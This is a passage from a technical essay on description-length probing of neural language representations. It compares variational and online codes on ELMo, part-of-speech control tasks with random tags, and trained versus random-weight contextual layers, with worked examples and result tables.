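| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (same as the prior) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |

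Alice saves 2.2 bits if the weight only has to be within about 0.5 of 2 rather than 0.1, because she can encode more of the file in her choice of value. A weight that has no effect on the predictions adds no bits, since she can leave its posterior equal to the prior. If she rounded to 0.001 instead, the first two columns would each grow by 3.3 bits and the net number of bits would stay the same.

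Even a weight held close to zero adds to the code length, however. A posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.6 bits. The probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that Voita and Titov use on ELMo has about 2 million weights. Keeping them all this close to zero would take over 5 million bits, more than the uniform code for the labels. So it helps to have a way of making large numbers of weights irrelevant together using few bits.

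### Removing neurons during training

Voita and Titov take their solution from Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, who wanted to shrink networks so that they would run faster and fit on small devices. In their layers, all the weights that carry the output of one neuron share a scale z. Each weight is a product:

w_ij = zᵢ × w̃_ij

Here i is the neuron the connection comes from and j is the neuron it goes to. The prior for each w̃_ij is N(0,1), so the formula above gives its code length. If the scale zᵢ shrinks to nearly zero, the w̃ values of neuron i no longer affect the predictions. Their posteriors can then return to the prior, where they add nothing to the code length. In a layer with 1,000 outgoing connections per neuron, shrinking one scale can remove the code length of 1,000 weights.

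Each neuron's scale also has a posterior. After training, the researcher divides the variance of each scale by its squared mean and removes the neurons whose ratio is above a threshold, since their scales are mostly noise. Louizos and colleagues set the threshold by eye and report that the neurons usually fall into two clearly separate groups.

Louizos and colleagues offer two priors for the scales, the half-Cauchy distribution and the log-uniform prior. Both favour values near zero but allow a few large ones. The log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/|z|, and it isn't a proper probability distribution because its total is infinite. The code length of a scale under this prior therefore contains an arbitrary constant, which their formula sets so that a scale that is pure noise has a code length of zero.

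On MNIST, their method with the log-uniform prior reduced a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 278 inputs and hidden layers of 98 and 13. About 11% of the weights remained, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 1.8%.

The results from Louizos and colleagues also qualify Blier and Ollivier's claim that even cleverly compressed networks take far more bits than the uniform code for image labels. The published results Blier and Ollivier used came to at least 400,000 bits on MNIST, twice the uniform code. But Louizos and colleagues shrank a convolutional network with about 430,000 weights by a factor of 771, while its error rate rose from 0.9% to 1.0%. At 32 bits per weight, the original takes 13.8 million bits, so the compressed version takes about 18,000, less than a tenth of the uniform code's 199,000. Even after adding the bits needed to encode the labels, a two-part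 code using this network would probably be much shorter than the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, the method shrank a much larger network by a factor of 116, which still leaves around 4 million bits. A two-part code can therefore work if the network is small enough and variational training has already been used to find the weights that don't matter.

### What changes in a standard probe

A researcher who already has an ordinary probe needs to make three changes:

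- **Layers.** Each ordinary layer becomes one of the layers described above, with a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. At each training step, the software draws fresh weights by adding random noise, scaled by the standard deviations, to the means.
- **Loss.** The KL term joins the usual cross-entropy. It counts once for the entire dataset, so if the software averages the cross-entropy over examples, the researcher has to divide the KL term by n as well. Otherwise the probe pays for its weights many times over, and training removes neurons it should keep.
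- **Training time.** Voita and Titov train for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, because removing neurons takes a long time.

If the number of epochs is fixed, Bob can repeat the training without development labels. The researcher also has no block boundaries to choose, and the codelength formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples. But the researcher does have to choose a prior and a family of posteriors, and the training is harder to get right than an ordinary probe's. Louizos and colleagues found that "warm-up", which means phasing in the KL term gradually, helped them avoid poor solutions. During warm-up, the loss is not yet a codelength.

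Voita and Titov consider the choice between the two codes mostly a matter of convenience. The online code is easier to implement because the probe doesn't change. The variational code also shows how many neurons remain in the probe, and in their experiments on ELMo far fewer remain for real tags than for random ones.

### Why should the two codes agree?

Both codes approximate a third one, the Bayesian code, which makes use of every possible probe at once. It gives the label sequence the average of the probabilities that all the probes give it, weighted by the prior:

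L_Bayes = −log₂ ∫ p_θ(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) α(θ) dθ

Suppose there are only two possible probes, each with a prior probability of 1/2. For every example, probe A assigns "noun" a probability of 0.9 and probe B assigns it 0.1. If the next three labels are all "noun", probe A assigns the sequence a probability of 0.729 and probe B assigns it 0.001. The average is 0.365, so the Bayesian codelength is 1.454 bits.

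Alice can get the same total by sending one label at a time. At first, she and Bob don't know which probe is better, so they give "noun" a probability of 0.5, and the first label takes 1 bit. That label makes probe A nine times as probable as probe B, which raises the probability of another noun to 0.82, or 0.286 bits. The third label takes 0.168 bits. The sum is again 1.454. This works for any set of probes because of the chain rule of probability:

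p_Bayes(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The Bayesian code is an online code in which Alice and Bob update their beliefs about the probes after every label. In the practical version, they use one trained probe instead of a weighted average of all probes, and they retrain it only ten times. The practical version's codelength can be longer or shorter than the Bayesian codelength.

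With the variational code, Alice might put all of β on probe A. The KL term is then 1 bit, the amount needed to name one of two equally likely probes, and the labels take 3 × 0.152 = 0.456 bits. The total of 1.456 bits is slightly more than the Bayesian codelength. The bit she uses at the start to name probe A corresponds to the extra bits she uses for the early labels in the online version, when she and Bob are still unsure about the probe.

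The variational codelength can never be shorter than the Bayesian one:

L_var = L_Bayes + KL(β ‖ exact posterior)

The exact posterior is the distribution over probes that follows from the prior and the labels by Bayes' rule. In the example, it gives probe A a probability of 0.9986. If β matches it, the last term is zero and the two codelengths are equal. Honkela and Valpola derive this equation with the arguments of the KL term in the order shown here. Blier and Ollivier reverse them, which is a mistake because the divergence is not symmetric.

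There is also a classical result that looks like a stronger reason to expect agreement. For a model with d parameters and a large number n of labels, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all take about

n H(y|x) + (d/2) log₂ n

bits. This requires strong assumptions, for example that the labels really come from the model and that different parameters always give different predictions. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of them. The formula doesn't describe the ELMo probe either. With 2 million weights and 950,000 labels, the second term would be about 20 million bits, whereas Voita and Titov's online codelength is 96,000 for the first layer. So if the two codes agree on probes, this theorem isn't the reason.

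### On images they disagreed

When Blier and Ollivier computed both codelengths for image labels, the variational code did much worse:

| Dataset | Uniform code | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199,000 bits | 22,200 bits | 4,100 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 166,000 bits | 89,000 bits | 45,300 bits |

The paper is inconsistent about the variational result on MNIST. The main table gives 22,200 bits and a test accuracy of 98.2%, while the text and an appendix table give 24,100 bits and 95.5%. The online code is five to six times shorter than either figure. For CIFAR-10, the codelength is the same throughout, but the accuracy is 66.5% in one place and 61.6% in others.

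These totals come from different networks, because Blier and Ollivier picked the network that compressed the labels best for each code. For the online code, this was a convolutional network with 8 convolutional layers on MNIST and one with 13 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network also used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The variational code did best with much smaller networks. This is a fair way to find the shortest message each code can achieve, but it doesn't show how much the codes' message lengths would differ on one fixed network, which is the situation in probing.

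According to the equation for L_var, the variational codelength can be long either because β is far from the exact posterior or because the Bayesian codelength is itself long. Blier and Ollivier considered two versions of each explanation.

In the first group, training may fail to find the best β. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Starting from random weights, variational training found a solution that needed 2.8 million bits to encode the model. When they started from weights they had constructed by hand, the model needed only 870 bits, and the network made no mistakes on the training examples. The loss was the same in both cases, so training from random weights had missed a solution whose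 model was more than 3,000 times shorter to encode. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the trouble to their prior, which adapts during training and had collapsed from several peaks to one. Blier and Ollivier used a fixed prior, so that failure can't explain their result. But Louizos and colleagues also had trouble with random starting weights, which left their large CIFAR-10 network 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than when they started from an already trained network.

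Even with perfect training, the variational code is longer than the Bayesian code if no β in the chosen family matches the exact posterior. Blier and Ollivier used a separate normal distribution for each weight, which can't represent dependencies between weights. Suppose the predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, each with an N(0,1) prior. The labels may determine the sum quite precisely but give no information about the difference. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the direction of the sum and 1 along the direction of the difference, the best pair of separate distributions gives a code 2.3 bits longer than the Bayesian code. The extra bits from many such dependencies could add up in a large network.

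Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because a network's hidden units can swap places without changing its predictions. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, one of the sizes Blier and Ollivier tried, has (256!)² equivalent versions. If β covers only one of them, Alice loses at most about 3,400 bits. That is less than a fifth of the gap on MNIST, so most of the gap must have other causes.

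In the second group, Blier and Ollivier think a bad prior is unlikely to be important, since normal priors with various variances and another type of prior gave similar results. The last possibility is that even the exact Bayesian code would be longer than the online one. Poor early predictions add to the Bayesian codelength, as they do to the online codelength. Blier and Ollivier left the question open, and nobody can settle it by computing the Bayesian codelength of such a network.

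Voita and Titov suspect that the cause is the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used. That method has no shared scales, so it can't switch off a neuron using few bits, while the layers from Louizos and colleagues can. This explanation is plausible, but Voita and Titov didn't test it by using those layers on the image datasets. On ELMo, where they used the same probe architecture for both codes, the total code lengths were close.

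A poor β makes the message longer than necessary, so a property can look harder to extract than it is. If training works better on one representation than on another, the extra length could reverse their ranking. Researchers can check for this by also computing the online codelength, and by repeating the variational training from several random starting points and keeping the shortest codelength.

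## Does description length tell real linguistic labels from random ones?

Description length distinguishes real part-of-speech tags from random ones on ELMo. In 2020, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task and measured codelength as well as accuracy. The real tags took fewer bits than the random ones at every layer, with both codes and with all ten probes they tried. But this result covers only one model and one task, and codelength doesn't rank ELMo's layers in the same order as selectivity.

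### The experiment on ELMo

The labels are the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, with 950,028 words for training and 56,684 for testing. In the control task, each word type again keeps one random tag. The probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. Voita and Titov chose it because Hewitt and Liang had found that its selectivity was low. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which computes a vector from the spelling of a word and ignores the context. Layers 1 and 2 use the context too. The codelengths are in thousands of bits:

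| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

The accuracies differ a little from Hewitt and Liang's because they come from the test set rather than the development set.

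At layer 1, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random tags are less than 6 points apart. With the online code, the real tags take about 0.10 bits per word and the random tags take 0.54, more than five times as many.

The random tags take more bits to encode with each layer. To predict them, the probe has to identify the word a vector stands for, which becomes harder as the vector contains more context. The real tags take the fewest bits at layer 1, where the probe can use the context to tell the noun "run" from the verb.

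At layers 1 and 2, the codelengths for random tags are at least twice as large as those for real tags. At layer 0, they are only 1.75 times as large with the online code and 1.64 times as large with the variational code, although Voita and Titov write that they are at least twice as large.

### Higher accuracy but a longer message

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong at this layer and codelength is right.

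At layer 0, "run" has the same vector wherever it occurs. If it is a noun half of the time and a verb the other half, no probe can encode its real tag in less than 1 bit on average. Its random tag never changes, so once the probe has learned it, encoding the tag for each later "run" takes almost no bits. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can learn the random tag of any word in the training data but can only guess the tags of other words, which limits its accuracy. The probe comes closest to that limit at layer 0, where the vector identifies the word.

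Suppose the probe hasn't seen "quietly" before. Since layer 0 reflects spelling, the word's vector probably resembles those of "softly" and "slowly", and a probe that has seen a few adverbs can guess the real tag. But the random tag of "quietly" is unrelated to that of "softly", so Alice needs several bits to send it the first time, and she has to do this for every word type in the corpus. With 40,000 types, the table of random tags described earlier takes up to 220,000 bits. The 302,000 bits at layer 0 are not far above that.

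Accuracy describes the probe after training, when it has already memorised the table. The codelength also includes the bits it took to get there.

However, whether real tags should have the shorter codelength depends on the size of the corpus. Alice sends the table of random tags only once, but she needs another bit for the real tag of each new occurrence of "run". On a much larger corpus, the random tags could therefore take fewer bits than the real ones at layer 0. That result would be correct, because a layer 0 vector has no context and so determines the random tag better than the real one.

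### How much of the probe is left?

The variational code also prunes the probe, which starts with 1,024 inputs and about 2.07 million weights. The table shows how many inputs and hidden units remain, and how many weights connect them to each other and to the 45 tags:

| Layer | Real tags: units left | Real tags: weights left | Random tags: units left | Random tags: weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
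| 0 | 406-33-49 | 17,000 | 427-214-137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | 664-55-35 | 40,000 | 824-272-260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | 750-75-41 | 61,000 | 815-308-481 | 421,000 |

At every layer, the probe for random tags keeps about seven times as many weights as the probe for real tags. The difference is mostly in the hidden layers. At layer 0, the two probes use nearly the same number of inputs, but the first hidden layer needs 214 units for random tags and 33 for real ones. This fits the explanation above, since a few dozen units are enough for general rules about spelling and context, while separating thousands of individual words takes many more.

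Pruning hardly affects accuracy. At layer 1, the variational probe gets 97.7% of the real tags right and 92.2% of the random ones, both slightly more than the standard probe.

Voita and Titov present these sizes as a substitute for Hewitt and Liang's search by hand, and the variational code shrinks the probe without anyone choosing a size. But it doesn't find the smallest probe that works. Hewitt and Liang got 97.2% on the development set at layer 1 with two hidden layers of ten units each, which makes about 11,000 weights. The variational probe keeps almost four times as many. Either the extra weights shorten the message by improving the predicted probabilities, or training failed to remove some unnecessary ones.

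### Ten probes and five seeds

To test how much the result depends on the probe, Voita and Titov also tried one hidden layer as well as the original two, each with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units per layer. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of these ten probes. The real tags had higher accuracy only with 50 units per layer, by 0.6 points with two hidden layers and by 1.0 with one. The codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten probes.

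For real tags, the codelength also barely changed from probe to probe. For random tags it changed a lot, as these online codelengths (again in thousands of bits) show:

| Layer | Real tags, range over ten probes | Random tags, range over ten probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

The highest values for random tags all come from probes with 50 units per layer, which are too small to memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary tags. At layer 2, for example, cutting the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 to 50 units each lowers accuracy on the random tags from 89.4% to 76.2%, but on the real tags only from 97.3% to 97.0%.

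Voita and Titov's claim that codelength makes a search for probe settings unnecessary holds for the real tags and for the order of the two tasks, but not for the size of the gap between them. At layer 0, the random tags take 1.7 times as many online bits as the real tags with one probe and 2.7 times as many with another. A researcher could therefore report a larger gap by choosing a smaller probe. The ten probes also differ only in depth and width, and none of them is linear.

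Voita and Titov then trained the default probe with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy on the real tags was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which put layer 2 ahead by about 57 words in the test set. The codelengths of the layers stayed well apart with all five seeds, so the probe's seed has little effect on how the layers rank by codelength. But Voita and Titov tested only one ELMo, so we can't tell whether another ELMo trained the same way would give the same ranking.

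### Do the two codes agree?

On ELMo, the variational and online codes agree well. Both rank the six combinations of layer and task in the same order by codelength, and the variational codelengths are 6 to 15% shorter than the online ones. On images, Blier and Ollivier had found the variational codelengths about two and five times longer.

For the real tags, the variational and online codelengths differ by 10,000 to 12,000 bits. About half of that comes from the first block of the online code, which takes 5,200 bits whatever the representation. The gap is larger when a small probe has to memorise random tags. For a probe with two hidden layers of 100 units, applied to layer 0, the variational code takes 261,000 bits and the online code 367,000.

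Voita and Titov call the agreement between the two codes surprising and take it as a sign that the results are reliable. The agreement makes it unlikely that the gap between real and random tags is an artefact of the online code's block boundaries or the variational code's prior, since each feature belongs to only one code. But both codes use the same vectors, labels and kind of probe, so a problem with the control task would affect both.

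### Codelength and selectivity rank the layers differently

Selectivity and codelength both separate real tags from random ones at layers 1 and 2. It would be natural to expect them to agree on which layer represents parts of speech best as well, but they don't:

| Layer | Selectivity (points) | Online codelength, real tags | Random codelength ÷ real codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 | 173,000 bits | 1.75 |
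| 1 | 5.6 | 96,000 bits | 5.4 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 115,000 bits | 6.2 |

Layer 2 has the highest selectivity, while layer 1 has the shortest codelength for the real tags. Both results hold for all ten probes, so neither is noise. If we divide the codelength for the random tags by the codelength for the real ones, layer 2 again ranks first, and this holds for all ten probes and both codes. The choice of best layer therefore depends more on whether the score includes the random tags than on whether it counts correct answers or bits.

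*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the field, mentions that two representations often keep the same ranking from one probe to another but may switch places when they are ranked by selectivity instead of accuracy. On ELMo, this reversal comes from the random tags. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.2 points on the real tags and by 2.5 points on the random tags. Layer 2 is more selective because words are harder to identify there, even though the real tags are no easier to predict.

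High selectivity is difficult to interpret. When layers are compared, a layer can gain selectivity just by losing information about which word it represents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That interpretation may be reasonable when comparing probes on one representation.

The codelength of the real tags has the opposite weakness, because a probe can shorten it by using the identity of the word, which helps a great deal in predicting its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 is more accurate only because words are easier to identify there, and its shorter codelength could have the same cause. Codelength shows where a probe can learn the tags most easily, but not whether the probe gets them from a representation of grammar or from the identity of the word. Voita and Titov themselves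 say that nobody knows the true ranking of layers 1 and 2 in advance.

### Is a control task a fair yardstick?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed criticism of control tasks. They object to both properties that Hewitt and Liang built into the task: the tag depends only on the word type ("structure"), and each type's tag is drawn independently ("randomness").

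In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The random tags have no pattern across words, which makes them harder to learn than real tags, but they also have no ambiguity, which makes them easier. At layer 0 these effects oppose each other, and accuracy and codelength give opposite results. A better control, which Voita and Titov didn't try, might keep the ambiguity and randomise only the names of the tags. "Love" would then be tagged, say, as a preposition when it is a noun and as an adverb when it is a verb.

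Structure and randomness together also make the task trivial in a sense. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best "probe" for it has no learned parameters. It looks up the tag each word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. They also ask why we should penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words, and a researcher who maximises selectivity ends up with a probe that is bad at memorising.

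These objections are strong against selectivity but weaker against codelength. A lookup table may have no learned parameters, but Bob can't fill it in until Alice has sent the labels, so memorisation already adds to the codelength. The codelength of the real tags also doesn't depend on a control task, so a researcher can report it without running one.

Part of speech may be a poor test case for both scores. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a tag is 3.61 bits if we know only how common the tags are. A probe on fastText reduces it to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT to 0.23. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText. If the word alone determines most tags, the results for part of speech may not apply to properties that depend heavily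 on context.

Voita and Titov compared real and random labels only for part of speech, although Hewitt and Liang had also designed a control task for syntax. In that task, the probe predicts which word each word attaches to, and each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Naming one of three rules takes 1.58 bits, so a table for 40,000 word types takes about 63,000 bits, less than a third of the table of random tags. The real task is also harder than tagging. A probe that is right 92.3% of the time, like the one-hidden-layer MLP that Hewitt and Liang trained, needs at least 1 bit to encode each label it gets wrong, which comes to over 70,000 bits on a corpus of this size. The random rule could easily have the shorter codelength here, even though syntax is real, because syntax is more complicated than a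 table with three possible entries.

### The representation affects the random labels too

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, since no language model has seen the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into a problem with this on GPT-2. Instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's vectors, they placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence and let GPT-2, with its own weights frozen, output the tag. They compared this prompt-based probe with an MLP and a linear probe:

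| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

The prompt-based probe has the lowest selectivity, which should mean that it does the most learning by itself. But when GPT-2's weights are random, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which should mean that it does the least. When Li and colleagues trained all three probes on random tags, replacing the trained GPT-2 with the random one lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prompt-based probe, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Training GPT-2 evidently makes random tags easier to learn from it, perhaps because it makes words easier to tell apart.

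Voita and Titov's results show the same dependence. The random tags take 302,000 bits to encode at layer 0 and 717,000 at layer 2, although the kind of probe is the same and only the representation has changed. So the codelength of a control task measures how easily a particular probe can identify words in a particular representation and memorise something about them.

The same point weakens a theoretical defence of control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues had argued that there is no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the two do come apart if we write the earlier formula for the probe's loss in terms of mutual information:

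loss = H(y) − I(y; x) + KL

The loss can be low because the representation carries a lot of information about the labels (large I(y; x)) or because the probe fits well (small KL term). They subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task and find that the difference equals I(y; x) for the real labels, up to an error that depends on how well the probe fits each task.

This derivation treats the random labels as independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task they depend on it, because the word determines the tag and a good enough probe can usually recover the word from the vector. A perfect probe shared in advance would let Alice send the random tags in almost no bits, probably fewer than the real ones, because some real tags remain ambiguous even in context. The random tags have longer codelengths in Voita and Titov's table because they take more bits to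 learn. This is a good argument for counting those bits, since mutual information alone would not rank the real tags above the random ones.

Zhu and Rudzicz also found that accuracy and loss can rank probes very differently. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT, in English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by selectivity, the gap between scores on the real and the control task. The rankings based on accuracy and on loss had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.13. Selectivity correlated at 0.09 to 0.16 with Pimentel and colleagues' "gain", which replaces the representation with one that ignores context instead of replacing the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is on par with the correlations between accuracy and loss, but all of these correlations are weak.

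### Control tasks on later models

Researchers still use control tasks, nearly always with accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, builds one for part-of-speech tagging. Results on other models show where the comparison becomes uninformative:

- **Few word types.** *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) probes BERT for, among other things, quantifiers and negation. There are so few of these words that a probe can easily memorise a random label for each, and selectivity is close to zero.
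- **Labels that belong to the word.** *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes Qwen2.5 and other models for a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "run", "runs" and "ran" share. For Russian, the selectivity of a linear probe on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is 0.01 at the embedding layer and 0.19 halfway up. For inflection, such as case or tense, it is 0.52 and 0.68. Predicting the lexeme is largely a matter of recognising the word, so the control task is almost the same task with different names.
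- **Unseen words.** *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tests whether models represent how many times a character occurs in a word, and uses different words for training and testing. Memorised labels can't help on new words, so the paper argues that a control task has no purpose there.

Selectivity can also be negative for a property that a model is clearly learning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through training. For two properties of the syntactic tree, selectivity rises steadily but is below zero at every checkpoint. The values are negative because a linear probe can easily recover the word from the vector and so predict its random label. The scores on the control tasks hardly change during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve is the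 curve for the real task shifted up or down.

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. It compares these probes with random labels and adds a second baseline, the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the questions. For part of speech, a baseline similar to the second would be a probe given the word without its context, which layer 0 of ELMo already provides.

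None of these studies measures codelengths for both real and random labels, and no one seems to have fully repeated Voita and Titov's experiment on a later model. Studies that use the online code tend to cite the ELMo result instead. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) adopts the code because probes can do well on random labels, and *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) uses only the online code, citing Voita and Titov's finding that the two codes agree. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) instead cites Blier and Ollivier's finding on images that the variational code is often much too long. With the online code, checking the gap between real and random labels on a current model would take only about as much computing power as training two ordinary probes per layer.

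## Does it tell trained representations from untrained ones?

Description length separates trained ELMo from a copy that has random weights above the embedding layer. At layer 1, the labels take fewer bits with the trained network on all seven of Voita and Titov's tasks, with both codes. Accuracy also ranks the trained network first on all seven, so this result is weaker evidence for using description length over accuracy than the result with random tags, where accuracy gave the wrong order at layer 0.

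### Random context on top of trained embeddings

The random copy comes from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random orthonormal matrices. Multiplying a vector by a square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length, so no information is lost. The copy still runs its LSTMs over the whole sentence, so the vector for "run" still depends on the neighbouring words. However, these layers have not been trained to pick out which features of the neighbours matter.

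Layer 0 keeps its trained weights, so the copy has everything ELMo learned about individual words. The comparison therefore measures the value of training the contextual layers, not of training the whole model.

### How a probe reads a phrase

Some of the seven tasks concern a phrase or a pair of phrases rather than one word. Tenney and colleagues designed a probe that handles all of them. It takes one or two spans, which are runs of consecutive words, and works as follows:

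1. The probe shrinks the vector of each word in a span to 256 numbers.
2. It computes a weight for each word and takes the weighted average, so a span of any length becomes one vector.
3. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors end to end.
4. An MLP turns the result into a probability for each label.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if ELMo has already mixed it into those vectors.

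| Task | Example question | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | What kind of word is "something"? | 48 | 2,070,382 |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase is "something bigger or deeper"? | 30 | 1,851,590 |
| Dependencies | What is the grammatical relation of "I" to "sure" in "I am not sure"? | 49 | 203,919 |
| Entities | What kind of thing is "Wind Cave"? | 18 | 128,738 |
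| Semantic roles | What role does "more" play in "find more"? | 66 | 598,983 |
| Coreference | Do "the followers" and "they" refer to the same people? | 2 | 207,830 |
| Relations | What connects "shaman" and "herbs" in "The shaman cured him with herbs"? | 19 | 6,851 |

The next table compares layer 0 with layer 1 of the random copy and layer 1 of trained ELMo. The online codelengths are in thousands of bits:

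| Task | Accuracy, layer 0 (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, trained (%) | Online code, layer 0 | Online code, random | Online code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
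| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The random copy is only 2.1 points less accurate for part of speech, but its codelength is 53% longer. Its codelength is 72% longer for semantic roles and 90% longer for constituents. The part-of-speech codelengths are higher than in the experiment with random tags because this corpus has more than twice as many labels.

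### Why does random context help?

Random context shortens the online code by 36% for part of speech and 39% for dependencies. At layer 0, a probe can't tell the noun "run" from the verb. In the random copy, the vector for "run" in "they run" also contains some information about "they". The probe can learn from the labelled data that a verb often follows "they", which reduces the uncertainty about the tag. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) warns that probes on random models may pick up only low-level patterns such as word identity, and the identity of neighbouring words is already very useful for tagging.

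When Tenney and colleagues had probes label the dependency between two words, a copy of ELMo with random weights got worse quickly as the words got further apart. Trained ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words.

Constituents illustrate the difference between having information and making it easy to extract. Tenney and colleagues also tested word embeddings with a small trained layer that looks at two words on each side, and these matched full ELMo on this task. The necessary information is therefore in nearby words, which the random copy should have access to. Yet random context shortens the online code by only 6%, while trained context halves it.

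Coreference is an exception. Its online code is longer with random context (65,000 bits) than with layer 0 (60,000), although accuracy is 0.8 points higher with random context. This contradicts Voita and Titov's statement that even random context is better than layer 0 with both codes, which Voita (2020) repeats in a blog post about the paper. Perhaps the code is longer because a probe can settle many pairs by checking whether the two phrases contain the same words, and random context makes that comparison harder to learn.

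### How much of the gain comes from training?

Voita and Titov measure how much compression improves over layer 0 and conclude that the gain is at least twice as large for the trained network as for the random copy. For part of speech, the online compression is 24.5 at layer 0, 38.5 with random context and 58.8 with trained context, so the gain is 14.0 for the random copy and 34.3 for the trained network.

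With the online code, the claim holds for all seven tasks at layer 1. With the variational code, it fails for part of speech (gains of 18.0 and 30.6) and narrowly fails for dependencies (3.7 and 6.9). At layer 2, the variational gains for part of speech are nearly equal (18.0 and 21.3).

Random context also looks less useful when measured by compression than when measured in bits. Compression has the codelength in its denominator, so saving a given number of bits raises it more when the code is already short. For part of speech, going from layer 0 to random context saves 168,000 bits and raises compression by 14.0, while going from random to trained context saves only 102,000 more bits but raises compression by 20.3. Random context provides 62% of the total saving in bits for part of speech, 68% for dependencies and 58% for relations, but only 12% for constituents and 9% for semantic roles.

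Tenney and colleagues found that the trained weights account for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over layer 0. They based that figure on F1 scores averaged over tasks, using probes that could combine all of ELMo's layers. Codelengths, measured in bits, show how much the contribution of training varies from task to task.

### Where the two codes disagree

The random copy has nearly the same codelength at layers 1 and 2 on every task, whereas trained ELMo changes between them. Voita and Titov attribute this change to the training objective and write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks. Three tasks complicate their account (codelengths in thousands of bits):

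| Task and code | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 2 | Random, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, online | 27 | 26 | 35 |
| Entities, variational | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Relations, online | 8.8 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Relations, variational | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Coreference, online | 51 | 55 | 65 |
| Coreference, variational | 50.3 | 56.8 | 54.3 |

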